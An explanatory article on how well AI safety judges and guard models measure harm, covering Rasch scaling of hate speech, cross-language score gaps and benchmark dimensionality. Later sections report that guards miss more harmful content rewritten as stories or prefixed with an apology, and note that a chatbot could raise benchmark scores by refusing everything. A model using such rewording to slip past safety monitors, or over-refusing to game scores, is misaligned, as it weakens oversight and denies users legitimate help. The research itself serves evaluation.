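The Rasch model can be rewritten to measure hatefulness by e^θ instead of θ, and it still gives exactly the same probabilities. Comments at 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are then at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the steps between them are no longer equal. Equal steps on the original Rasch scale are equal changes in the log-odds of a harsher label, but they may not be equal changes in the harm that comments do to people.

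### Language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same ten questions. Their main comparison used 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. They fixed θ for each comment and δ for each item at the values estimated from human ratings, then used the models' answers to estimate each model's α.

All nine models had a lower α than the median human rater, so they chose hateful labels more readily. Among them, GPT-5.4 had an α of −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B had −0.76, so GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring labels were about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to choose hateful labels less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

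The prompt can also cause differences of this size. Reversing the order of the questions cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful label by nearly half. The effect was significant for only four of the nine models, the four least capable.

If α were the only difference between models and people, adding a constant would put a model's ratings on the human scale. To check this, Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and item, which allows a model's ratings to be unusually high or low on a particular question. Of the 90 terms, 30 were significant, while chance would produce about nine even at 0.1, the loosest significance level they report.

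All nine models said yes more readily than expected to the general question of whether a comment is hate speech, but mostly less readily than expected to the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. One comment abusively told an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only 22% of the models called it dehumanising. About 88% of both people and models agreed that another comment, about violence against disabled people, called for violence, but 75% of people and 11% of models said it called for genocide.

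Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the severe questions more literally and apply the general label more broadly. This is a concern for users of guard models, because their "safe or unsafe" question resembles the general one. A model that readily flags hateful comments may still underrate the worst of them when asked to grade them.

The researchers also built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but placed the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further apart. Two scales can therefore put texts in a similar order but differ in the distances between them, so a high rank correlation with human ratings is weak evidence that a score measures an amount of harm.

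Agreement between the models also did not guarantee that an item's answer options were in order. The models agreed well on the violence item, but some of its harsher labels were easier to reach than the milder ones before them. All of this evidence comes from one set of mostly English comments and concerns hate speech, which is a much narrower construct than harmfulness.

### Differential item functioning

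A model that is unusually reluctant on one question is an example of a more general problem. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when an item works differently for groups with the same level of the trait. One way to test for it is to add the group to the formula for passing an item:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃(θ × G)

G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, group membership makes no difference once θ is known, as Meredith's definition of invariance requires. If only β₂ is nonzero, the log-odds differ between the groups by the same amount at every level of θ. If β₃ is nonzero, the difference depends on θ.

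For a safety judge, θ can be a text's true harmfulness, P the chance of an "unsafe" verdict, and the groups two languages or two styles. With β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1, the two kinds of DIF look like this:

| Harmfulness θ | First group | Second group, uniform shift (β₂ = −1, β₃ = 0) | Second group, varying shift (β₂ = 0, β₃ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
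| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The uniform shift makes every text in the second group look safer, and adding 1 to those texts' log-odds corrects it. The varying shift makes mild texts look worse and harmful texts look safer. Adding a constant can't correct this, and comparing averages could miss it, since both groups average 0.50 in this table. A filter would still block more of the second group's harmless texts and let through more of its harmful ones.

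Sachdeva and Boudol tested for uniform shifts between comments about different groups of people and found significant ones for 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models chose hateful labels more readily than expected for comments about Muslims, and generally less readily for comments about gay people. The comparison treats the human scores as correct, so some of these shifts could reflect the human raters' biases instead of the models'.

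### How many dimensions do safety benchmarks have?

The strongest tests for a single dimension so far concern chatbots rather than texts. They test whether safe behaviour is one trait, which matters for safety judges because researchers often average the judges' verdicts into one score per chatbot.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines several benchmarks, to find out whether its scores reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of the four relevant datasets, nearly every chatbot passed nearly every item, so the team concentrated on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and analysed 81 chatbots' results on 398 items. Two language models had graded each response, and the team counted a pass only when both gave a perfect score.

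One dimension was too few to model the audit's results well. The best one-dimensional model gave the held-back results a typical probability of 72% (a geometric mean calculated from the published log-loss). A three-dimensional model gave them 77%, with one dimension each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model with seven dimensions, one for each subject area, did only slightly better, so the audit doesn't establish exactly how many dimensions are needed.

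Copyright items stood out most. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the chatbot has memorised it, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. When they removed these items, adding a second dimension raised the typical probability only from 75% to 76%, although it helped in all five of their tests. The tendency to refuse direct requests also correlated at 0.79 with the tendency to refuse requests inside scenarios. A single score is therefore a reasonable rough summary of refusal on the remaining items, but would be a poor one with copyright included.

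The team then looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. Among models with the same overall refusal score, 13 items worked differently for the two developers. When the team matched models separately on each of the three dimensions, only one item still showed DIF, a request inside a scenario. Matching by subject area left two, both about cybercrime. No items showed DIF between closed and open models.

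Combining several traits in one score can create this pattern. Suppose one developer's models are better at refusing copyright requests and another's are better at refusing cybercrime requests. Models from the two developers with equal total scores would then differ on both kinds of item, even if every item properly measured its own trait.

But DIF nearly disappeared partly because the cut-off was strict, to allow for the number of items tested. At a looser cut-off, which would flag about 20 items (5%) by chance, the analysis flagged 94 items with the single score and still flagged 50 with the three separate scores. Some differences between the developers probably remain. The tests also covered only uniform shifts, and 32 models are few for this kind of analysis.

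*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 192 chatbots and eight benchmarks. Among the 134 chatbots with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variation in ability across the benchmarks, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The paper calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

HarmBench had a strong negative correlation with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. A chatbot could therefore raise its average score across mostly refusal-based benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. Each benchmark's items also varied greatly in discrimination, so the simple Rasch model didn't fit any of the eight. Claiming an interval scale here, as was done for hate speech, would require different items or stronger evidence.

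The third factor may reflect the scoring method more than harm. Its two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones in the set that score responses by looking for particular strings of text. A shared scoring method can make two benchmarks correlate even when they measure different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names are summaries and that it isn't clear from the data whether there are two dimensions or three.

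Language models may differ along fewer dimensions than people do. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes that a single ability may be enough to describe them because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. That may hold for tests of knowledge, but the two safety studies are evidence against extending it to safety.

### Safety or general ability?

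Even if safety scores fit on a single scale, that scale could measure something other than harmfulness. If more capable chatbots get better safety scores simply because they are more capable, the scale measures ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently.

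The correlation between safety scores and ability depended on the metric. In R-Judge, models decide whether records of agents' actions are safe. Their balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but their accuracy on the harmless records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. After adjusting for knowledge, safety scores had no clear link with success at ordinary tasks. The sample was too small to rule out a substantial link, so this result doesn't show that the benchmarks measure something separate from ability.

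A model can also score as safe because it is incapable. AgentHarm, another of the four, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models and was one of the weakest on the test of scientific knowledge.

### Should different harms share a scale?

Critics of a combined score argue that violence, fraud and self-harm have no common unit. Yu and colleagues write that safety "is not a unitary concept" and recommend that benchmarks define each harm they measure. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing risks, uses only the rank order of harms because the distances between psychological, financial and physical harm may not be measurable. People might agree that bodily injury is worse than losing money without agreeing on how much worse.

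Even ranking harms by severity is difficult if we know only their categories. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points out that a privacy harm can be a draft that someone can still delete or a disclosure that nobody can undo. A scale that ranked privacy harms below violence would rate a minor scuffle as more harmful than the publication of a witness's address.

Supporters of a common scale reply that any policy has to trade harms off against each other. A moderation team that can review only 100 posts has to choose between threats and scams. Applying the same cut-off to every category involves the same kind of choice, as does Inan and colleagues' rule of taking the highest category score. An explicit scale at least lets people see the trade-off and object to it.

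In *SafetyAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built a judge of this kind. It lists the people an answer to a prompt might affect and the good or bad effects on them. It scores each effect by multiplying weights for the type of action and for the effect's likelihood, extent and immediacy, then adds up the harms and subtracts the benefits. Operators can inspect and change all 28 weights.

The team set the weights by fitting them to 500 prompts labelled harmful or benign. Defamation ended up with a higher weight than harm to children. Minor effects had almost no weight, and all larger effects had the same weight regardless of their extent. The score therefore hardly graded severity, as one would expect from yes-or-no labels. An ordinary guard model trained on the same labels could weigh harms just as oddly, and its users would have no list of weights to check.

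Other projects set a common scale by definition. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a safety dataset, uses three severity levels for 19 categories of harm, based on how widely the harm spreads and what it takes to recover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale whose top level includes both more than a million deaths and financial losses of $100 billion or more. If those two lower limits are equivalent, a death is worth $100,000. Few people would accept that figure if someone proposed it directly, but they can dispute it only because the scale is written down.

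Ordinary people's judgements of severity can also be expressed in money. For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content. Participants said how much they would fine someone for posting the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once. They also rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale.

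In the United States, the average rating for images of child exploitation was 1.88 times the rating for "engagement abuse", such as clickbait. When measured in money, the ratio was almost 15 to 1. In every country, the amounts grew roughly exponentially from the least to the most severe content. A five-point scale can hide such differences because nobody can answer above 5.

The amounts don't establish the true spacing, though. An open-ended question can lead people to give very large numbers, so Jiang and colleagues had to cap extreme answers and rescale each person's responses to a common range. The countries also disagreed about the order. The sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury each differed in rank by as much as 45 places out of 66. A single international scale would have to override some of these judgements.

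The argument for explicit trade-offs is convincing as advice about decisions, but the exchange rate between harms is a value judgement, not a fact about harm. The safest course is to measure each kind of harm separately and state the weights when combining them. Suppose chatbot A does 2 units of harm through violence and 6 through fraud, while chatbot B does 4 and 3. With equal weights, B is safer, with a total of 7 to A's 8. If violence counts double, A is safer, with 10 to B's 11. Better measurement wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about the weights. But if A did less harm of both kinds, it would be safer under any positive weights.

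## Do scores mean the same in every language?

Suppose a safety judge gives an English text an unsafe probability of 0.62, which is a log-odds of 0.49, and scores a faithful translation one unit of log-odds lower, at −0.51, which is a probability of 0.38. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would block the English version and let the translation through.

If translation lowers every text's score by exactly one log-odds unit, an operator can set the second language's cut-off at a log-odds of −1 (a probability of 0.27), and the filter will make the same decisions in both languages.

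But a judge may also be worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones in the second language, and changing the cut-off can't fix that. Suppose harmful and harmless texts have average log-odds of 2 and −2 in English, but only 0.5 and −0.5 in the other language, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At a probability cut-off of 0.5, the filter misses 2% of harmful English texts and blocks 2% of harmless ones. In the other language, both error rates are 31%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.27 for that language cuts misses to 7% but blocks 69% of harmless texts. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is 0.998 in English and 0.76 in the other language.

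### Perspective and German

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri et al., 2025) found that Perspective scores German content as significantly more toxic than content in other languages. On average, a moderator relying on Perspective would act against four times as many tweets and users when scoring the German text as when scoring its English translation.

*Toxic Bias* (2023), a preprint, cites a study that used Perspective to score QAnon messages on Telegram and found German and Portuguese messages more toxic than English ones. Perspective's scores may run high in those two languages in particular. *From One to Many* (2024) describes a small test in which researchers machine-translated 50 hateful English sentences into five languages. The average score was higher in German and Portuguese than in English, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese. Perspective itself could therefore account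 for some or all of the difference found on Telegram.

*From One to Many* also cites earlier work in which Portuguese comments scored as less toxic when translated into English. The English version scores lower whether it is the original or the translation, so the difference can't be explained only by translation softening the text.

### The same cut-off in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. Native-speaking experts had written or validated the test cases. Some were implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs or swear words. Others were harmless look-alikes, such as a reply that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

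One of the systems, a multilingual toxicity classifier, made different errors in different languages at the same cut-off. Its typical score on harmless cases ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. At a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 42% of harmless cases in French and 58% in Portuguese, and it missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. French speakers would therefore get less protection, and Portuguese speakers would have more harmless content blocked. Across the eleven languages, it tended to miss less hate where it flagged more harmless cases (a rank correlation of −0.73).

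Separate cut-offs could even out these errors but wouldn't remove many of them, because the classifier's AUROC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese. The three guard models did better in most languages. The table shows their AUROCs in selected languages and the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the hateful cases a person labels correctly and the harmless cases they label correctly. For yes-or-no answers, it equals the AUROC.

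| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Qwen3Guard, 8B | PolyGuard, 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The smallest guard's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.73 across the eleven languages. With the larger guards, the average AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine of the languages, but AUROC hardly improved in Arabic and romanised Hindi. A stronger judge's scores can therefore be less comparable across languages than a weaker judge's. PolyGuard had been trained on Arabic and Hindi, and native speakers could tell the cases apart, so neither missing training data nor unreadable texts fully explains the result.

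PolyGuard also shows that both kinds of error can be common in the same language. In Arabic, it flagged 69% of the harmless cases, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the implicit hate, more than in any language except Hindi. Raising the cut-off would reduce the false flags but increase the misses.

Reporting only false alarms or only misses can be very misleading. The 8B Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the implicit hate in Hindi, compared with 9% in English, but it flagged only 20% of harmless Hindi cases, its lowest rate in any language. A reader who saw only the 20% figure could conclude that the model treats Hindi speakers well.

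A judge's measured error rates will differ somewhat between languages by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a judge's true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, with 100 cases per language, its measured rates in the best and worst languages would differ by 9.2 points on average. The 8B guard's gap in missed hate was 69 points, and chance would produce only about 24, so the guard does miss more hate in some languages than in others.

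Its cause is less certain. The cases in each language cover the same functions but are not translations of one another, so some languages may have harder cases. The guards were also used outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to chatbots. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and their paper argues for judging behaviour instead of vocabulary. The figures don't depend on that argument, though, and the test cases are public.

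### What a threshold for each language can do

The most thorough test of per-language thresholds concerns ordinary classification rather than safety. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose what a user wants from 59 options, such as setting an alarm. An application acts on the choice if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise passes the request to a person. When someone asked for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all three, but its confidences were 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker got an automatic answer.

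The researchers sent 1,000 requests in 51 languages to three such models. Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. For gpt-6-luna, expected calibration error (ECE) was about the same in every language, even though the share of requests the model handled automatically was up to 32 points lower than in English. ECE didn't show this gap because a model can be equally well calibrated in two languages but less certain in one of them.

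Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, aiming for a 5% error rate among the requests handled automatically. English was still 17 to 19 points ahead of the average of the other languages. The thresholds corrected for a shift in confidence, but outside English the models were also worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

Setting the thresholds takes more labelled data in every language than an operator might expect. One statistical test was meant to guarantee, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. With 300 labelled requests per language, it could do so in 63% of trials for one model, 55% for another and 11% for gpt-6-luna. A safety team would face the same problem with rarer events, because it needs enough harmful messages in each language to estimate how many the judge misses.

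Translating every request into English before classifying it reduced the gap at the 0.9 threshold to about 1 point, but English still led by 7 to 14 points with separate thresholds aimed at 5% error. Translating first may also help a safety judge, but a mistranslation could hide a threat, which is more serious than annoying someone who is setting an alarm.

### Judges that contradict themselves in translation

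In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether six general-purpose models, acting as judges, changed their verdicts when shown the same content in different languages. They machine-translated 356 English questions, each with a chatbot's response, into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Of these questions, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about a person, and 56 concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects.

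Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every response, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it was culturally sensitive. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The table shows how well each judge agreed with itself across the six languages.

| Judge | "Safe?", advice and decisions | "Safe?", violence and crime | "Refusal?", violence and crime |
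|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | undefined | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Command A | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The judges were very consistent about whether a response to a violent request was a refusal, which is usually obvious from the wording. They were less consistent about whether it was safe, and much less so on advice. Cultural sensitivity was the least reliable criterion overall, with an alpha as low as 0.02 for Gemma on the violent requests.

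Raw agreement between languages hides much of this. Command A gave the same safety verdict on advice 98.7% of the time, but it rated nearly everything safe, so chance alone would have produced about 98.5% agreement. GPT-4o mini rated every one of these responses safe in every language, so its perfect agreement doesn't show whether it would recognise an unsafe response in Telugu.

In one example, Gemini rated an English response safe and its Hindi translation unsafe because the translation lacked warnings, although the English original lacked them too.

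Agreement between different judges was worse. On the safety of advice, alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages, including English, so most of that disagreement has little to do with language. Claude Haiku rated most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. The published French and Farsi results for advice are identical on all six criteria, probably because of a copying error, but alpha was below zero in the other four languages too. On violent requests, agreement was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu.

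The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it shows that a judge's verdicts conflict with each other but not which of them is wrong.

Consistency has a similar weakness as a goal for developers, because a guard that flags every prompt would be 100% consistent. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, define a guard's cross-lingual consistency as the share of parallel prompts that it gives the same label in English and another language. They report that MrGuard, their multilingual guard model, was more consistent than the other guards they tested, especially on unsafe prompts.

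On one benchmark for detecting toxic prompts, MrGuard's F1 was 91% in the five languages it had trained on and 87% in three it hadn't: French, Hindi and Swahili. WildGuard, which had trained only on English, scored 65% and 34% on the same two groups. Training in several languages evidently helps, even in languages outside the training set.

### Cases where the gap is small

Some guards do about equally well in many languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026), a study of safety training for models that read images and text, compared Qwen-Guard's verdicts with human labels in ten languages and found an average accuracy of 92.9%. Accuracy was lower in English (90.6%) than in Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and French, the highest of these at 96.1%. The percentages fit a sample of 128 responses per language, so the gap between English and French would be only seven responses and could be chance. *IndicGuard*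 (2026) reports an F1 of 89% in English and 88% over all its languages for a guard model trained on Indian languages.

These results are encouraging for anyone who needs a filter, but they don't establish that the scores are comparable across languages, because the same F1 can come from different mixtures of errors. Suppose a guard is tested on 100 harmful texts and some harmless ones in each of two languages. In the first language, it catches 90 of the harmful texts and raises 20 false alarms. In the second, it catches 80 and raises 7. Its F1 is 86% in both, but its scores probably run lower in the second language, which would bias a comparison of averages.

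Agreement can also collapse for reasons other than a shift. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, collected 18 chatbots' responses to harmful prompts set in Bangladesh, most of them in Bengali. They compared Llama Guard 4's verdicts with those of a Claude model they had checked against native speakers. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.014. They attribute this to different thresholds, because Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of responses while Claude called 54% at least partly unsafe.

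A stricter threshold alone wouldn't produce a kappa as low as 0.014. If Llama Guard 4 had flagged only responses that Claude also considered unsafe, kappa would have been about 0.27. A kappa of 0.014 means Claude was hardly more likely to judge the flagged responses unsafe than the rest, and moving Llama Guard 4's threshold would not fix that. The overall kappa also includes responses to English prompts (38% of the total), so it can't isolate the effect of Bengali.

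### Unsafe chatbot or blind judge?

Safety benchmarks often report that a chatbot is less safe in one language than another. Such a result depends on both the chatbot and the judge. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model to separate the causes, but their results concern the chatbots, not the judges. They tested 16 chatbots from five developers in up to four sampling settings each, for a total of 61 configurations, and used GPT-5.2 to judge every response.

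The prompts were 315 harmful requests in ten languages, and each configuration answered every version ten times. The model extends item response theory, which the previous section introduced:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

- θ is the chatbot's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt.
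- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, a form of differential item functioning (DIF).
- α is the prompt's discrimination.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For the other languages, the data alone can't determine γ and τ, since raising γ by 1 and lowering every τ by 1 gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language and assumed their τ values were close to zero.

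Many GPT models were least safe in languages with little training data, as people usually expect, and often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's, were least safe in English. Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked 300 pairs of responses from configurations that were least safe in English and confirmed the labels, finding detailed help in English and short refusals in the other language. Failure to understand the prompt explained little of the difference.

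The equation has no term for the judge, so a judge's errors distort the estimates of the other terms. Suppose α is 1, a chatbot's θ is 2, and a prompt's β is 0. In English the chance of a safe response is 0.88. In another language, γ + τ is 2 and δ is 0, so the true chance is 0.50. If the judge recognises only half of the unsafe responses in that language, the recorded share of safe responses will be 0.75. The model will then estimate γ + τ as 0.9 instead of 2, which understates the extra danger by more than half.

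If the judge fails to detect harm in a language to the same extent for every chatbot, its scores may still rank the chatbots correctly within that language, but comparing those scores with English ones will be misleading.

Zhang and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5.2, by having two people rate 300 responses, 30 in each language. Agreement with the judge was good overall, with an average kappa of 0.87. It averaged 0.75 in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, where native speakers assessed the responses, and 0.91 in the six languages where the team relied on Google Translate. The samples are tiny, but machine translation may have removed the details that would lead a native speaker to disagree with the judge.

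### When translation changes the harm

Any evidence that relies on translated texts is open to the objection that a translation may be less harmful than the original. Zhang and colleagues found that "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in the benchmark they used, and a judge ought to give that translation a lower score. In another example, a request about drugging a drink had become one about stealing it.

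Most translations don't have such errors. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found problems with 11%, including 4% that were poor or unintelligible. Mistranslation can ruin individual comparisons, and bad translations were overrepresented among the most extreme values of τ. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it doesn't account for the general pattern.

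An accurate translation can still change how harmful a prompt is. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers review 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of them, for example because the prompt referred to an American racial slur or to the FBI. In some cases the prompt also seemed less threatening or less specific in the other culture.

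Prompts translated from English also leave out local harms. Islam and colleagues searched 12 English safety datasets, containing more than 80,000 prompts, for 20 terms tied to harms in Bangladesh. Only one of the terms appeared, and it appeared once. "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, but *yaba*, the name used in Bangladesh for pills that contain it, never did. A judge could therefore score every translated prompt consistently and still fail on the requests that Bangladeshis write.

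Texts written by native speakers avoid translation artefacts. Yao and colleagues used requests that people wrote in 16 African languages, which human translators then put into English. The models still handled the English versions automatically more often, by 25 to 33 points, so English's advantage did not come from being the original language. But texts written separately in each language are harder to compare, because a Swahili collection may be more or less harmful than an English one.

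Human ratings alone don't settle the question either. In Islam and colleagues' study, two native speakers who labelled the responses agreed with each other less (a kappa of 0.59) than one of them agreed with the Claude judge (0.67). In the hate-speech test, French annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless look-alikes hateful. They may have applied a stricter standard than other annotators, or the French cases may have been more offensive.

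Three checks help to narrow down the explanation, and each leaves something open:

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation into the original language | Gross changes of meaning, such as "hot-wire" becoming "warm" | Changes in tone or cultural meaning |
| Labels from native speakers | That the judge is right to pass a text because it is harmless in that language | Whether raters in different countries use the same standard |
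| Ratings of both versions by the same bilingual people | That one version is more harmful, at least to those raters | Whether people who speak only one of the languages would agree |

Back-translation takes little effort, but a good match can hide a change in meaning, and a poor match can appear when the meaning hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues wrote versions of prompts full of local slang and references, which tend to come back into English quite different. A volunteer for each language rated 100 examples from 0 to 2, where 0 meant the safety label had changed, 1 meant the label was intact but the meaning had changed, and 2 meant both were intact. The hardest versions still averaged 1.75 in Russian, but 1.32 in Arabic. A poor match after back-translation therefore doesn't prove that the harm has changed, but it is a reason to ask a native speaker.

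Matched ratings give the most direct evidence about a shift. For each pair of texts, a researcher can fit

difference in log-odds = c + k × difference in human rating

where both differences are the translation's value minus the original's. If c is zero, pairs that people consider equally harmful get equal scores on average. If c is −1, the judge takes one unit off every translation for no reason that the raters can see. In the opening example, the text lost one unit of log-odds. If bilingual raters give both versions 3 out of 4 for harm, the loss is the judge's error. If they give the original 3 and the translation 2, the judge may have been right to lower its score.

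The researcher still has to decide whose ratings count. If the score is meant to measure whether a text breaks a company's worldwide policy, raters in every country should apply that policy, and a difference between them is an error to correct. If it is meant to measure how much the text harms its readers, the judge's scores should reflect local differences. Criticism of the Thai royal family, one of the sensitive topics in SEA-Guard's benchmark, could then deserve a higher score in Thai than in English, and a test that required equal scores would wrongly count that difference as an error.

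## Do scores change with style when the content does not?

A translation can change how harmful a text is, which complicates comparisons between languages. Rewriting a text in the same language gives a researcher more control. If a chatbot explains a crime first as a list and then as a story, a score that measures harm should stay about the same.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this on four judges: WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench benchmark's classifier. They took 100 human-labelled chatbot responses, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and the information. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and agreed with them almost every time.

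Lists made little difference to the judges' verdicts, but stories made a large one:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 50): original → story | Harmless responses flagged (of 50): original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36. For the first three judges, the stories led to more misses and fewer false alarms, which is what a general drop in scores would cause. Llama Guard 3 changed slightly in the opposite direction. The samples are small, and WildGuard's rise amounts to five texts. Text added to mislead a judge can cause far more errors than a change of style.

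The human labels record only whether a response is harmful, so they can't show that the amount of harm stayed the same. In the published example, a response about how terrorists might infiltrate a government agency becomes a gothic tale. Both versions mention social engineering and malware, but someone looking for a plan might find the tale harder to use. A judge that calls the tale safe is wrong by the annotator's standard, but one that lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.85 may be right, because the tale may be less harmful.

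### An apology in front

Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a request, so a judge could come to associate apologies with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added a one-sentence apology to the start of chatbot responses and left the rest unchanged, including the harmful content. Their 11 judges were general-purpose models, now a few generations old. The judges compared two responses at a time and either chose the safer one or called a tie, so the results measure shifts in pairwise preference rather than changes in scores.

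In the first test, each judge compared a response with the same response plus an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the apology, with net preferences (the share of wins minus the share of losses) ranging from 39% to 97% for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R had a net preference of 49% against apologies, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference either way.

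Even a tiny bias could produce a net preference of 97%. If a judge internally rates the plain response 0.700 and the apologetic one 0.699, and always picks the response with the lower number, it will pick the apologetic one every time.

The second test is a better measure of the effect's size, because the apology had to outweigh real differences between responses. The judges compared responses from two different chatbots, and the researchers added the apology to all of one chatbot's responses. That chatbot's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by at least 10 points with four other judges, but fell by 8 points with Command R. A 15-point rise could turn a 45–55 loss into a 60–40 win.

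Other additions had smaller effects. A fake citation lowered win rates by up to 8 points. Making a response longer without adding information changed them by at most 2 points, although people often suspect judges of favouring long answers. A judge's agreement with human raters did not reliably predict how sensitive it was to these additions. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%, but was among the least sensitive to apologies.

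### Paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* tested six guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families on reworded responses. The cleanest part of the test used human-written refusals, which are harmless however they are phrased. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.02 probability of being unsafe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a probability of 0.59.

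Averages can hide such jumps. The larger Llama Guard 3 gave a refusal in pirate talk an average unsafe probability of about 0.04, compared with 0.001 for a standard refusal, but on at least one prompt the two scores differed by 0.98. Liu and colleagues found that this guard's response scores depend partly on the prompt, which may be why the effect of the same rewording varies by prompt, from nothing to almost the whole scale.

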